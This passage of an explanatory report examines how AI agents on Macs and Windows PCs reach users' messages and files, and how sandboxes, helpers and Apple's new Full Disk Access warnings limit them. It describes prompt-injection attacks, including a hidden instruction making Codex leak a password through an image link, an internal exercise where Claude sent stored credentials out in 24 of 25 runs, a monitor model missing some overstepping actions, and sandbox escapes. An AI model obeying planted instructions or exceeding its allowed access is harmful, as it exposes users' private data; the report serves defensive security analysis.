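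Infobae's *OpenAI corrigió una falla que dejaba expuestas las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the flaw could let a local program abuse the permissions granted to ChatGPT. If the user had installed the Messages plugin, those permissions would include Full Disk Access. Neither Infobae nor Clubic describes an attack on chat.db, but a command running as part of ChatGPT with that access should have been able to open the file.

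OpenAI fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-100754, in version 26.924.20706 and listed it in its security log on 25 September. A spokesperson, Shane Bauer, said the company was still improving its security practices but recognised it needed to move faster. Infobae found no confirmed victims and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix.

Wardle needed about a dozen lines of code for his demonstration. He compares AI agents to a building's caretaker with keys to every room. He has also reported another problem to OpenAI, in the connection between ChatGPT and its always-on assistant, Dots. OpenAI was still reviewing that report in early October. He planned to give a broader talk on flaws in Mac AI apps at the Objective by the Sea conference in November 2026.

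### Has malware on the Mac already won?

Both attacks began with malicious code on the victim's Mac. People often object that such flaws hardly matter because an attacker who can run code on the Mac has already compromised it. Meta made a mild version of this argument in its reply to Wardle, and in 2024 Jeff Johnson made a similar one about ChatGPT's unencrypted conversations.

Mysk's *Silent Replacement of Trusted macOS App Executables* (2026) shows that once a user has opened an app downloaded from the web, a program running with the user's ordinary rights can replace that app's main executable. The altered app then starts without a security warning. According to Mysk, Apple decided that this behaviour did not require a security fix. The altered app shouldn't automatically get the original's TCC permissions, because those permissions depend on the code signature. But if it asks for Full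 Disk Access again under a familiar name, many users will probably agree.

TCC exists to keep protected data from programs that are already running. Mysk demonstrates this with Apple's Notes, where an attempt to copy the app's data from the command line fails even with administrator rights. Malware in Alice's account can do a lot of damage, but TCC prevents it from simply opening chat.db.

Apple also treats failures of this protection as security flaws, which it would have little reason to fix if the protection were useless once malware was running on a Mac. In late September 2025, Mysk's researchers found that an attacker could use Apple's own Archive Utility to get round the protection if the user ran a script and dragged a particular file. Like Muse, Archive Utility was a trusted program acting for an untrusted one. CyberInsider's *macOS flaw allowed rogue apps to access chat and browser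 data* reports that Apple fixed this flaw in macOS 26.4. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists another fix, for a flaw that might have let an app "access sensitive user data".

The requirement that malware already be present is also easier to meet than it sounds. Moonlock's *macOS vulnerability allows hackers to bypass security warnings* quotes a security commentator, Gerchow, who calls malware running with the user's ordinary rights "the single most common outcome of every infostealer campaign" of the past three years. Infostealers are malware that collects passwords and personal data. Moonlock sells security software for Macs, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but users can easily let malware in by mistakenly pasting one bad command.

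These flaws matter because an attacker can reach more by using the agent. To read the messages on a Mac without an agent, malware would have to defeat TCC or persuade the user to grant access. With a flawed agent, it could use permissions the user had already granted. Wardle told Ars Technica, as TechRadar reports, that instead of writing a comprehensive program to steal data, "we can just leverage the AI assistant itself". Using Muse also gave him the location of an iPhone, which control of the Mac would not ordinarily provide. The objection is a good reason to consider these flaws less serious than one that lets a stranger take over a clean Mac, but they can still cause harm.

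### When the inducement is text

Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy without any malware on the Mac. The attacker only has to get the agent to read their text, for example in an email or on a web page. The argument that the attacker has "already won" doesn't apply here, because the attacker may start with no access to the computer.

A flaw in OpenAI's Codex app for the Mac shows how this works. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry that OpenAI supplied to a public register of security flaws, the app displayed web images that the model's answer linked to. A hidden instruction in something Codex read could make the model write an image link with sensitive data in the address. The app would then request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker's server.

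Suppose Alice asks Codex to fix a problem that a stranger reported in her software. The report contains a hidden instruction to end the answer with an image whose address contains her database password. She might see a broken picture at the end of the answer, but by then the password has left her Mac, even though she didn't click on anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) lists source code and API keys, which give programs access to online services, among the data an attacker could obtain.

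In this attack, the model was allowed to read the data and used it to write the address, and the app was allowed to use the network and used it to request that address. Signature checks would not have stopped the attack, because the request came from OpenAI's app. TCC would not have stopped it either if Alice had already allowed the app to read the data.

### Remedies in the design of an agent

#### A separate helper with the permission

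One remedy is to remove the agent's Full Disk Access and grant it to a small helper with its own signature and bundle identifier. OpenClaw recommends a signed app or helper for Accessibility, and the same approach works for messages. The agent requests Bob's messages from this week, and the helper opens chat.db and returns only those. If the agent or one of its scripts tries to open chat.db directly, macOS blocks the attempt.

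This works only if macOS treats the helper as a separate program, not as part of the agent's app or of Terminal. The agent must also have no other way to get the permission, so Alice must not run it from a terminal that has Full Disk Access.

The helper should accept only narrow requests. If it opens any file the agent names, it has the same flaw as Hardy's compiler. If it returns at most 100 messages at a time, copying a history of 150,000 takes 1,500 requests, and the helper could start refusing them long before the copy is complete. The limit is still app-enforced, but it depends on a small program with fixed rules rather than on a language model that reads strangers' emails.

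#### Checking who is asking

A helper that responds to every program on the Mac would give all of them access to the messages, so it has to check the caller's signature. The ChatGPT flaw shows that this check isn't enough if the caller is an interpreter that will run anyone's script. A safer design would reject interpreters or allow them to run only scripts that are part of the signed app.

If Alice's agent runs on an ordinary copy of Node, the helper would find Node's signature and couldn't distinguish the agent from any other JavaScript program running on Node. The helper could recognise the agent reliably only if the agent were itself a signed app.

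Checking the caller doesn't help against prompt injection, because the request comes from the genuine agent, which has been misled. The agent can still obtain only what the narrow requests allow. For sensitive data, such as login codes, the helper could also show Alice the request in its own window and wait for her approval, so the agent can't approve it for her.

#### Settings that other programs can't change

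Any setting that determines where an agent sends data or what it may do needs protection from other programs. The simplest protection is to remove the setting, as Meta did to fix Muse. An address fixed in the app's signed code is harder to change unnoticed than one stored in a preferences file.

If a setting has to remain adjustable, the agent can check its value before using it. Muse could have refused to send its token to any server that didn't belong to Meta, even after the address had changed. Transcribing speech on the Mac, as Wardle suggested, would have made the address unnecessary. Moving a setting to a folder such as Documents won't protect it, because TCC's folder controls don't prevent writing. A confirmation on the settings screen won't help either if another program can edit the stored value directly.

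## Agents confined to their own account or virtual machine

A helper that opens only chat.db protects one kind of data, so Alice would need other helpers for her mail and browsing history. A more general remedy is to give the agent a separate account or machine that holds none of her files, and then share the folders it needs. The agent should then be able to read only what she has shared. Four setups from 2025 and 2026 are designed to work this way, but each can give the agent access to more than its user expects.

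### Windows 11's agent workspace

An unsandboxed Mac app needs Alice's consent to list her Documents folder, but an ordinary Windows desktop program doesn't. Each file on Windows has an access control list of the accounts that may open it, and a program runs under the account of the person who started it. Windows therefore checks whether Alice may read the file, not whether she wants this program to read it. A Mac with Unix permissions but no TCC would work much the same way.

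*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, reports that by default OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the account that installs it. The agent can therefore open any file that account can, including the access keys OpenClaw stores.

Microsoft's agent workspace, an experimental feature of Windows 11, gives each agent its own standard account. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares sharing files with this account to sharing them with a relative or coworker who uses the same PC. The access control lists that let the user's own programs read the user's files block the agent from reading them. The agent also has its own desktop in a separate Windows session, which limits what it can see of the user's desktop. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in other apps to do jobs such as organising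 files.

#### Six folders and a consent prompt

An agent in the workspace can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning on the feature originally gave agents read and write access to all six, and users had to turn it off to limit that access. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) pointed out that this was broad access for a workspace Microsoft described as separate and limited.

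A preview build documented in December 2025 added a consent prompt. Each agent now has a settings page where Alice can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". The choice appears to cover the six folders as a group, so she can't allow access to Downloads but not Pictures. She has to authorise any folder outside those six separately.

The rest of Alice's user profile stays closed, including AppData, the folder where browsers and many chat programs keep their data. But agent accounts can read any folder open to all signed-in users, such as the public profiles, without a permission prompt. On many PCs this probably includes folders she created directly on the C: drive, because Windows usually lets every account read those.

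The larger remaining risk comes from the six folders. Many people keep nearly all their documents there, and an agent with consent can change the files as well as read them. Microsoft warns that prompt injection could make an agent send data out or install malware. Its description of the workspace covers access to apps and files but includes no limit on network connections.

#### Status in late 2026

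The workspace is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for the whole PC. Microsoft's support page calls it a preview, but it is unclear whether that has changed. By October 2026, Microsoft was promoting another mechanism, Microsoft Execution Containers. PCtipp's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz* reports that it is generally available on Windows.

A container limits which files and networks an agent can use and enforces those limits while the agent works, according to Infobae's *Microsoft habilitó que Copilot busque, ordene y envíe archivos propios* (2026). Codex, OpenClaw and GitHub Copilot already support containers, while Claude Code and Perplexity plan to. This suggests that each agent's developer must choose to adopt containers, much as a Mac developer chooses to use the app sandbox. An agent that runs in Alice's own account without a container still has the same access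 she does.

Microsoft is also expanding what its own assistant, Copilot, can do, and will add separate switches for reading files and recent activity, taking actions in Windows, and using AI models on the device. Dinheiro Vivo's *Copilot ganha ‘mãos’ no Windows e Microsoft aperta controlo financeiro* (2026) reports that the company presented these file actions at its Ignite conference, along with isolation containers meant to prevent improper access to the operating system.

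### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains its design. Willison (2026) praised the document in a blog entry of 30 May because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.

The first version of Cowork ran on the user's Mac inside a virtual machine built with Apple's Virtualization framework. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel and file system. Cowork mounted two folders from the Mac, the workspace the user had selected and a settings folder called .claude, so that they appeared inside the virtual machine as if they were stored there. If the agent looked for chat.db, it would find no such file, rather than get a refusal from TCC. Passwords and other credentials stayed in the Mac's keychain.

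Anthropic chose such a strict boundary because most Cowork users are not programmers, and it didn't expect them to judge whether a shell command was safe. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. In every mode, the sandbox can access the whole folder, so attaching three files individually exposes much less than attaching the folder they are in. Individually attached files are read-only, according to Anthropic's guide to data handling.

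#### What later versions moved out

Under the strict design, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, because the agent loop, which exchanges messages with the model and carries out its decisions, ran inside the machine. Anthropic moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out local MCP servers, small programs that give an AI assistant extra tools through the Model Context Protocol standard.

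The virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs, so Anthropic considers the security impact of moving the loop minimal. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that in local sessions the loop itself now reads and writes files in connected folders, directly on the Mac, and that "an application-layer permission system" keeps it to those folders. This app-enforced limit replaces the system-enforced one that the virtual machine had imposed on the loop. If Alice had given the Claude app Full Disk Access for some other purpose, only Anthropic's own code would keep the loop's file tools out of chat.db.

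9to5Mac's *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, gain full access to all files* reports that security researchers also got a local session to reach files outside the folders its user had selected.

#### The move to Anthropic's servers

Cowork has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). On personal plans, tasks that users started on their computers before 6 October continue to run there, and new ones run in the cloud. Each session gets an environment that Anthropic removes when the session ends.

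A session in the cloud can't read any of Alice's local files until she connects a folder in the Claude desktop app, and it can reach that folder only while the app is open. Running in the cloud removes the risk of code escaping from a virtual machine on her Mac, but Anthropic's servers process every local file the agent opens. A local session could sort a folder of scans with a script and send the model only the file names. In a cloud session, the script runs on Anthropic's servers, so the scans have to be sent there too.

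Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does. Alice can widen Claude's access without sharing more folders, for example by connecting her email account or by allowing computer use, in which Claude looks at her screen and clicks in apps she has approved. No sandbox separates computer use from the screen, so Claude could read her conversations in Messages if she approved that app.

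A local MCP server runs with the same permissions as any other program on her Mac. If she installed imessage-mcp and macOS let it open chat.db, Cowork could use it to read messages from any conversation, even if she had connected only a folder of holiday photos.

The network limits have similar exceptions. Traffic from the cloud environment goes through a proxy that the agent can't change, and the proxy allows only approved destinations. Enterprise customers start with no network access. But these limits don't cover web search, the tool for fetching web pages, MCP servers or Claude's browser extension. Anthropic also found that data in a shared folder can leave through a network route the sandbox permits.

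### A separate macOS account for OpenClaw

A Mac owner can build something like the Windows workspace with an ordinary second user account. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends a separate operating-system user, computer or rented server for each person or group whose members trust one another. This matters because OpenClaw, by default, runs commands on its host without asking for approval. Its developers describe the optional approval rules as guardrails and advise anyone who needs a strong boundary to use sandboxing and a separate host.

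Halfday, which develops tools for agents, describes one such setup on macOS 15 in its guide *Securing Your AI Agent on macOS with User Isolation*. The setup took about 20 minutes. Halfday created a standard account called hexagent and a workspace folder that hexagent and the owner share. It gave the agent, OpenClaw, a key for a single code repository instead of the owner's personal key. OpenClaw now starts with the Mac and runs as hexagent.

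The agent's account can read its own home folder, shared parts of the system, and any files that other users' permissions let it read. To give the agent other files, the owner copies them into the workspace.

#### The account that could read its owner's files

Other users may have left more files open to their agents than they realise. McEachen & Co.'s *Your AI Agent Has Read Access to Every File on Your Computer* describes how a Mac mini owner who works in business operations, not security, set up a standard account for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's built-in audit found only that the firewall was off. The owner then switched to the agent's account and was able to list the files in the personal home folder on the same Mac. The owner reports that documents, downloads and OneDrive files were visible.

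The cause is uncertain, as the owner admits. macOS normally closes Documents, Desktop and Downloads to other accounts, but the home folder that contains them may be open, and folders that a user or a sync program adds to it don't always get the same protection. This would explain the OneDrive files better than the documents. The only test described listed file names, which doesn't show that the agent could read the files, because Unix permissions control listing and reading separately. But a listing of someone's home folder still reveals a good deal about them, and the owner had created the account to prevent this.

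The owner fixed this with a single command, chmod 700, which closes the home folder to every other ordinary account. This protects everything inside, because a program has to pass through the home folder to reach the files. The agent's account then got "Permission denied". The agent had been running with the old permissions throughout setup and testing.

Halfday's guide sets the home folder to chmod 750, which still lets members of the folder's group open it. On a Mac, that group is normally staff, and new accounts normally belong to it. The agent may therefore still be able to open the home folder, although the guide includes a command to check that access is denied. Using chmod 700 instead removes the group's access.

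#### Full Disk Access in the agent's account

An agent with its own account can also have its own Messages identity. OpenClaw's *iMessage deployment patterns* describes a dedicated macOS user signed in to Messages with a separate Apple ID. The tool that reads messages in that account may still need Full Disk Access.

Full Disk Access is much less dangerous in the agent's own account, because the chat.db there contains only the agent's conversations. Unix permissions still prevent the agent from reading Alice's copy. But Full Disk Access applies to every account on the Mac, so if Alice later ran the same tool in her own account, it could open her messages without a new approval.

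The agent's account can still connect to any address, because Halfday found no good way to restrict one user's outgoing connections on a Mac. Halfday estimates that someone who took over the agent could reach one code repository, the agent's Signal messages and the Mac's temporary folder. That is little compared with everything in the owner's account, provided the owner has copied nothing sensitive into the workspace.

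### A dedicated computer

If Alice runs the agent on a separate computer, she doesn't have to worry about forgotten permissions on her own files, because the files aren't there. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that holds sensitive data, and suggests a dedicated device or a separate cloud server instead. It warns that a container or virtual machine may not be enough without further safeguards, such as limits on outgoing connections.

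A Mac mini suitable for running an agent costs $599 or more, according to McEachen & Co. Engadget reports that enough people have bought one for this purpose to contribute to shortages in 2026.

Once Alice signs in to the empty computer with her own Apple account, Messages in iCloud can bring in the message history from her phone, and iCloud Drive and iCloud Photos can add her files and pictures. An agent there with Full Disk Access could read almost as much as it could on her main computer.

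This may be what happened to Jason Aten. If Muse found his conversation in the Messages database on his Mac mini, that computer must have been receiving his personal messages. The Mac mini in the McEachen case had a similar weakness. Its owner bought it to keep OpenClaw away from personal files, but then kept a personal account on it that contained OneDrive files.

OpenClaw tells companies that share an agent not to sign its machine in to personal Apple or Google accounts, or to personal browser and password-manager profiles. The same advice makes sense for one person at home, who can instead create an Apple account for the agent and forward things to it as needed.

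*24 Hours with OpenClaw (Including Sleep)*, one user's description of setting up a separate Apple account for the agent, reports that the new account could receive messages immediately but couldn't send any for about two hours. The user expects many people to use their main Apple account instead, and adds "Yikes". An unattended Mac also needs FileVault, its disk encryption, turned off, because otherwise it waits for a password after every restart. Without FileVault, a thief could get at the Mac's data more easily.

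Even on a well-separated machine, the agent can access whatever Alice sends to it and any online account she signs in to there. If she gives the agent her main email password so that it can book a restaurant, it can search her mail from an otherwise empty computer.

### Measured effects

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Some of the approvals were surely correct, but Anthropic believes that people paid less attention as they received more requests.

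In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands without asking for permission. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Programmers who see fewer prompts might read them more carefully.

The figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented, and Anthropic doesn't report how many employees it covers or how long it measured them. It also provides little evidence about limits on reading, because the sandbox, as Anthropic later described it, lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the workspace, and blocks the network by default. Most of the convenience may therefore come from limits on writing and network access. A sandbox that also blocked the agent from reading most folders might produce more prompts, since it would keep asking for access to files it couldn't open.

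In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to read stored login credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to distrust hidden instructions helped little, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have prevented this.

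Claude Code can also use a second model to approve or block actions. That model misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic recommends using it with a sandbox, not instead of one. These are the company's own measurements, but several are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

### The cost in usefulness

Microsoft demonstrated its new Copilot with a task that an agent confined to its own account or virtual machine could not do without access to the user's files. According to Infobae, an executive asked the agent to answer a request from his accountant. It searched several folders for the tax documents, renamed them, compressed them and drafted an email with the file attached, then waited for his approval to send it.

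Suppose Alice wants the same help. Her payslips are in Documents, a donation receipt is in Downloads, and Bob has sent her an invoice in a chat app. In all four setups, the agent can't read any of these at first, provided that the other accounts on the machine can't open her home folder.

| Setup | What Alice has to do | What the agent can then read |
|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | Approve access to the six folders, and save Bob's invoice in one of them | Everything in those folders |
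| Claude Cowork | Connect Documents and Downloads, or one folder of copies | Everything in the connected folders |
| Separate macOS account | Copy the papers into the shared workspace | The copies |
| Dedicated computer with its own Apple account | Send the papers to it | The copies |

The setups in the last two rows expose the least, but Alice has to find and copy the papers herself, which is the slowest part of the job. If she forgets the donation receipt, the agent can't find it. She can save effort by connecting her whole Documents folder to Cowork, but that exposes every contract and medical letter she keeps there.

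IMDA calls this an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and asks users to choose deliberately instead of accepting the default settings. How much helpfulness is lost depends heavily on the task. Confinement barely limits a programming agent, the example Logan Iyer of Microsoft uses to explain the new containers, because it needs only one project folder and a few tools. An agent that is supposed to notice which of yesterday's texts still need an answer has to read Alice's current messages, and she can't provide those by copying a folder once.

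## Apple's new Full Disk Access warning

An agent that has to keep up with Alice's messages on a Mac still needs Full Disk Access. In autumn 2026, Apple decided to keep this permission but show users a much more alarming screen before they grant it.

### The October announcement

On 2 October 2026, Apple published a post for developers titled "Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS", which Gruber reproduces. Apple says Full Disk Access largely sidesteps the controls on private data, and the only reason it gives for having the permission is that backup apps need it to function properly. It accuses "some developers" of using the permission in ways that could expose files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple adds that communication apps with this access can compromise the privacy of the people their users write to.

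Apple promised new controls that would let an app get this level of access only through "very explicit user action", but it didn't describe them or give a date. It didn't name any company, though Gruber has no doubt that it meant Muse and similar agents. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, notes that the post came only days after the dispute over Muse. According to Engadget, the desktop apps of OpenClaw, Dots and Muse often encourage users to grant Full Disk Access.

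Apple is right that many users don't understand the permission, but it doesn't mention its own part in the problem. File managers, security programs and terminals, as well as backup apps, have relied on Full Disk Access for years. Apple has also never offered a narrower permission for developers who want to search messages.

### The screens in macOS 27.3

Until now, an app could get onto the Full Disk Access list by trying to read a protected file without permission. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that macOS refuses and records the attempt. The app can then appear in the list with its switch off, and its developer only has to send the user to that page and ask them to turn it on.

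The first beta of macOS 27.3, released on 3 November, contained an unfinished change to the Full Disk Access list. A code researcher known as pdfu found a feature flag (a hidden switch for functions under development) called FDA_WARNING. If turned on, the flag would keep apps that had been refused access off the list, so the user would have to add them by hand. It was off in that beta, and pdfu found no warning attached to it.

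The warning arrived in the second beta on 16 November. Screenshots described in Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* show roughly how it works:

1. The user selects the app that wants Full Disk Access.
2. macOS shows a screen with the words "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from", followed by the app's name.
3. The user has to review and approve the things the app will be able to do. They include reading, changing, deleting and exporting all her data, viewing her hidden and recently deleted photos, and browsing the web as her.

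Browsing as the user presumably means using the browser cookies that keep her logged in to websites, which an app with Full Disk Access may be able to copy. The new process also encourages her to limit the app to specific folders, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. If she approves everything, the app gets the same access as before.

#### Control of other apps

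At the same time, Apple changed the Accessibility permission, which lets one app operate others and had been renamed "Device Control and Data Access" in macOS 27. Version 27.3 splits it into two permissions: Accessibility, for assistive technologies such as screen readers, and "System & App Protection Override", for other apps that control the Mac or run automated tasks.

The override permission can be narrower than the one it replaces, because the user can choose which apps it covers. IBTimes Australia gives the example of an agent that may work with Mail but not Messages. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Users can also require an app to ask every time it needs access. Punto Informatico's *Agenti AI* describes this as compulsory, but IBTimes Australia and Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) describe it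 as optional. That is more plausible, because a tool for arranging windows would be useless if it needed approval for every window.

Alice could easily misread the per-app choice. If she has given ChatGPT Full Disk Access, it can still open chat.db, the Messages database, even if she lets it control Mail but not Messages. The override setting limits which apps ChatGPT can operate, not which files Full Disk Access lets it read.

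### Release and existing permissions

At the start of December 2026, the new screens existed only in test versions. Apple released the third developer beta on 30 November, according to Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026). TuttoTech's *Sono disponibili le Beta 3 “per lo sviluppo” di iOS 27.3* (2026) expected the finished version by mid-December, based on the previous year's schedule.

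The third beta made Full Disk Access slightly easier to grant. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the + button now shows apps that recently requested the permission, though users still can't drag an app into the list.

It also removed a way to turn off the warnings. After the second beta, someone published four Terminal commands on X that switched off parts of the new system. According to the German site ifun.de in *macOS 27.3: Entwickler kritisieren Apples neue Zugriffsabfragen*, two of them disabled the Full Disk Access warning after a restart. They required administrator rights, but an agent's installation guide could have told users to paste them in. TecnoAndroid reports that the third beta removed some of these switches but doesn't specify which.

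The new rules apply only to new requests. If Alice gave ChatGPT Full Disk Access in August so that it could read her messages, it keeps the permission after the update and she never sees the warning. The people Apple says it is worried about, who granted access without understanding it, therefore won't see the warning either. They would have to find the setting and turn it off themselves.

Users' old permissions may also carry over to a new computer. Six Colors (2026), a website about Apple, reports that macOS now keeps many earlier permission choices when a user moves to another Mac, and shows fewer security warnings during the first 24 hours. Six Colors wrote this in May, before the new screen existed, and doesn't specify which warnings are reduced. But someone who buys a Mac mini for an agent is most likely to set the agent up on the first day, so Apple would need to exempt the Full Disk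 Access warning from the reduction to make sure they see it.

Developers of backup and assistive apps can request an entitlement that keeps the old process for new installations. According to Help Net Security, apps Apple already knows keep the old process for now, even without the entitlement.

### The case for a frightening screen

Gruber, who writes about Apple, gives Full Disk Access to several apps that couldn't function properly without it. He worries that Apple will restrict it too much, and that he might have to authorise those apps by hand every time they do something.

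He nevertheless makes a good case for stronger warnings. He estimates that there are around 150 million Mac users and believes that most of them have little technical knowledge. They are used to the iPhone, where an app can't get their mail or encrypted messages even if they agree to everything it requests. They assume the Mac works the same way, so they approve each request from an agent and believe that Apple is still protecting them. On a Mac, those approvals give the agent access to almost everything on the startup drive.

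He bases his estimate of users' knowledge on impression rather than measurement. He also doesn't know how many people have complained to Apple about agents, and asks readers who work in its stores to tell him. But the mistake he describes is easy to make, and an on-screen warning that the Mac can no longer protect the user's data corrects it directly.

Gruber hoped for a "sufficiently scary warning" that experienced users could accept to get a Mac that works much like today's. The second beta comes close to this for Full Disk Access, which Apple made harder to turn on but did not remove.

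### The developers' objections

Other developers object more to the permission itself than to the warning. According to ifun.de, they complain that Apple has added alarming screens but still doesn't provide suitable ways to do everyday jobs. For instance, a file-search tool may need to know only where files are, not what they contain, but may have to request far more access.

Utilities need Full Disk Access for different tasks. The file manager Fileside needs it to work with protected folders inside ~/Library and to calculate the total size of the user's home folder, which includes files it can't otherwise access. A user who never does either can leave the permission off.

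Security software needs Full Disk Access more. ESET, which makes antivirus programs, tells Mac customers that its products can't work properly without access to protected data. Until they grant it, they see the message "Your computer is not fully protected". On macOS 27.3, a new customer who grants access may then see a warning that her Mac can't protect her data from ESET. Apple has announced entitlements for backup and assistive apps, but antivirus programs don't obviously belong to either group.

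#### Warnings that don't match the permission

Software developer Wojciech Kulik says the new screens are inaccurate, ifun.de reports in *macOS 27.3: Apples neue Warnhinweise führen in die Irre*. He mainly criticizes the screens for the System & App Protection Override permission. Granting it takes nine clicks, and users see a large red symbol and must confirm several risks one by one. Window managers such as Rectangle and Magnet and the launchers Alfred and Raycast need this permission.

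The screens warn about access to personal files, browsing history, and the banking and health websites where the user is logged in. Kulik points out that the permission doesn't itself open protected files, record the screen, or capture typing in protected password fields. He thinks Apple has confused what the permission grants with what someone might do by abusing it.

Apple can reasonably reply that the user cares about the second of these. An app that can press buttons in Safari could open a bank's website while Alice is logged in, even if it never reads a protected file. But Kulik also notes that Apple shows identical warnings for Mac App Store apps, even though technical restrictions greatly limit their ability to control other apps. Screenshots in the article show the same warnings for Apple's own TextEdit and Calculator.

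This is a more serious fault than exaggeration. If Alice sees the same red screen for a tool that moves windows and an agent that reads emails from strangers, the screen can't help her decide which to trust. She may refuse both, which hurts small developers. Readers of ifun.de already say they are suspicious of free utilities they would once have tried. Or she may install three harmless tools, conclude that she can ignore the red screen, and approve the agent as well. ifun.de finds similar inaccuracies in the Full Disk Access screens.

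Testers quoted by Help Net Security found they couldn't dismiss the menu-bar indicator, and one called it "super annoying" for window managers they had already approved. If a window manager keeps the indicator on all day, the indicator won't draw attention to an agent.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Research on earlier screens of this kind is discouraging. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, examined the list of permissions that Android then showed before it installed an app. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

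Android has since replaced that list with requests that appear while an app is running, and Apple's screen is far harder to overlook. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a larger study by Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, is more relevant to Apple's screen. It used data from more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to ordinary users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption. People do heed some warnings, and how often they do depends a great deal on the design and the situation.

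Alice has more reason to continue past Apple's warning than someone who sees a malware warning. That person has usually just followed a link and loses little by turning back. Alice has chosen the agent, installed it and opened System Settings because the agent won't work without Full Disk Access. She may also be following instructions from the agent to expect a red screen and approve every item. Requiring nine clicks would make accidental approval almost impossible, but she could still complete them without understanding what she approved.

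People probably become less careful when they are asked repeatedly. Anthropic concluded this about Claude Code's users, who approved about 93% of its requests. A warning that appears once for each app should have less of this effect than the option to ask every time.

Apple has already tried repeated prompts. TidBITS's *macOS 15 Sequoia’s Excessive Permissions Prompts Will Hurt Security* (2024) describes a beta that asked users every week, and after every restart, whether an app could continue to record the screen. The writer, who takes many screenshots, found the prompts infuriating and argued that they make users less aware of security. He also noticed that the button for opening System Settings had the same effect as the button for continuing to allow access. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person using a beta, though it is consistent with Anthropic's experience.

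Friction can work better against scammers who depend on large numbers of careless victims. According to Six Colors, Apple made it so laborious to open software it hadn't checked that most scammers switched to persuading people to paste commands into Terminal. In macOS 26.4, Apple began blocking certain pasted commands with a warning, and made the check more lenient on Macs with developer tools. Six Colors gives no figures, but the sequence suggests that a barrier can shut down one method and push scammers towards another.

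The terminal could be the next way for agents to get Full Disk Access. If Alice gives Terminal Full Disk Access, the warning names Terminal. An agent she starts there a month later gets the same access through the attribution chain, and macOS probably won't show her a warning that names the agent.

None of this tests Apple's screen itself. A useful test would have people install a real agent and then ask them whether it could read their mail, photos and messages from five years ago. If most people who granted access answered correctly, the screen would have done what Apple promised, even if nearly everyone clicked through it.

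### Narrower permissions for one thread

Even with a warning, Alice can still only allow access to everything or nothing. Developers quoted by ifun.de propose permissions that allow only reading, expire after a set time, or exclude certain folders. They also want apps to be able to declare in advance which folders they need, so users don't have to select each one.

In the earlier example, Alice asks an agent to summarise the 60 messages she and Bob exchanged this week, out of 150,000 in her database. The table compares several possible permissions, assuming the agent has no other access.

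| Permission | What it would prevent | What it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access, but read-only | Changing or deleting files | Tools that move, clean up or restore files |
| Full Disk Access for one hour | Reading after the hour is over | Agents and backups that run unattended |
| Messages only | Reading mail, browsing history and backups | Little, if other apps can still request more |
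| One conversation | Reading every other thread too | Searching all messages, or finding texts that need an answer |
| None, as on the iPhone | Any direct reading of messages | The ChatGPT plugin, macos-messages and similar tools |

A read-only permission would do almost nothing for Alice's privacy here, because an agent needs only read access to summarize her data or leak it. It would still help against an agent that deletes things by mistake.

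A time limit does little to restrict how much an agent can copy. At 2 kilobytes each, 150,000 messages come to 300 megabytes, which a modern Mac can copy in about a second. Uploading them at 20 megabits per second would take two minutes. The limit would protect Alice against problems that arise after access expires, such as a bad update next month or a hidden instruction that arrives overnight, but not against an agent that misbehaves while it is summarising Bob's messages.

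#### A permission for messages

A messages-only permission would be the most useful change for the least disruption. If one of Bob's texts contained a hidden instruction to search Alice's mail, her agent would get an error if it tried. A similar instruction could still make it read her other message threads, including any with login codes.

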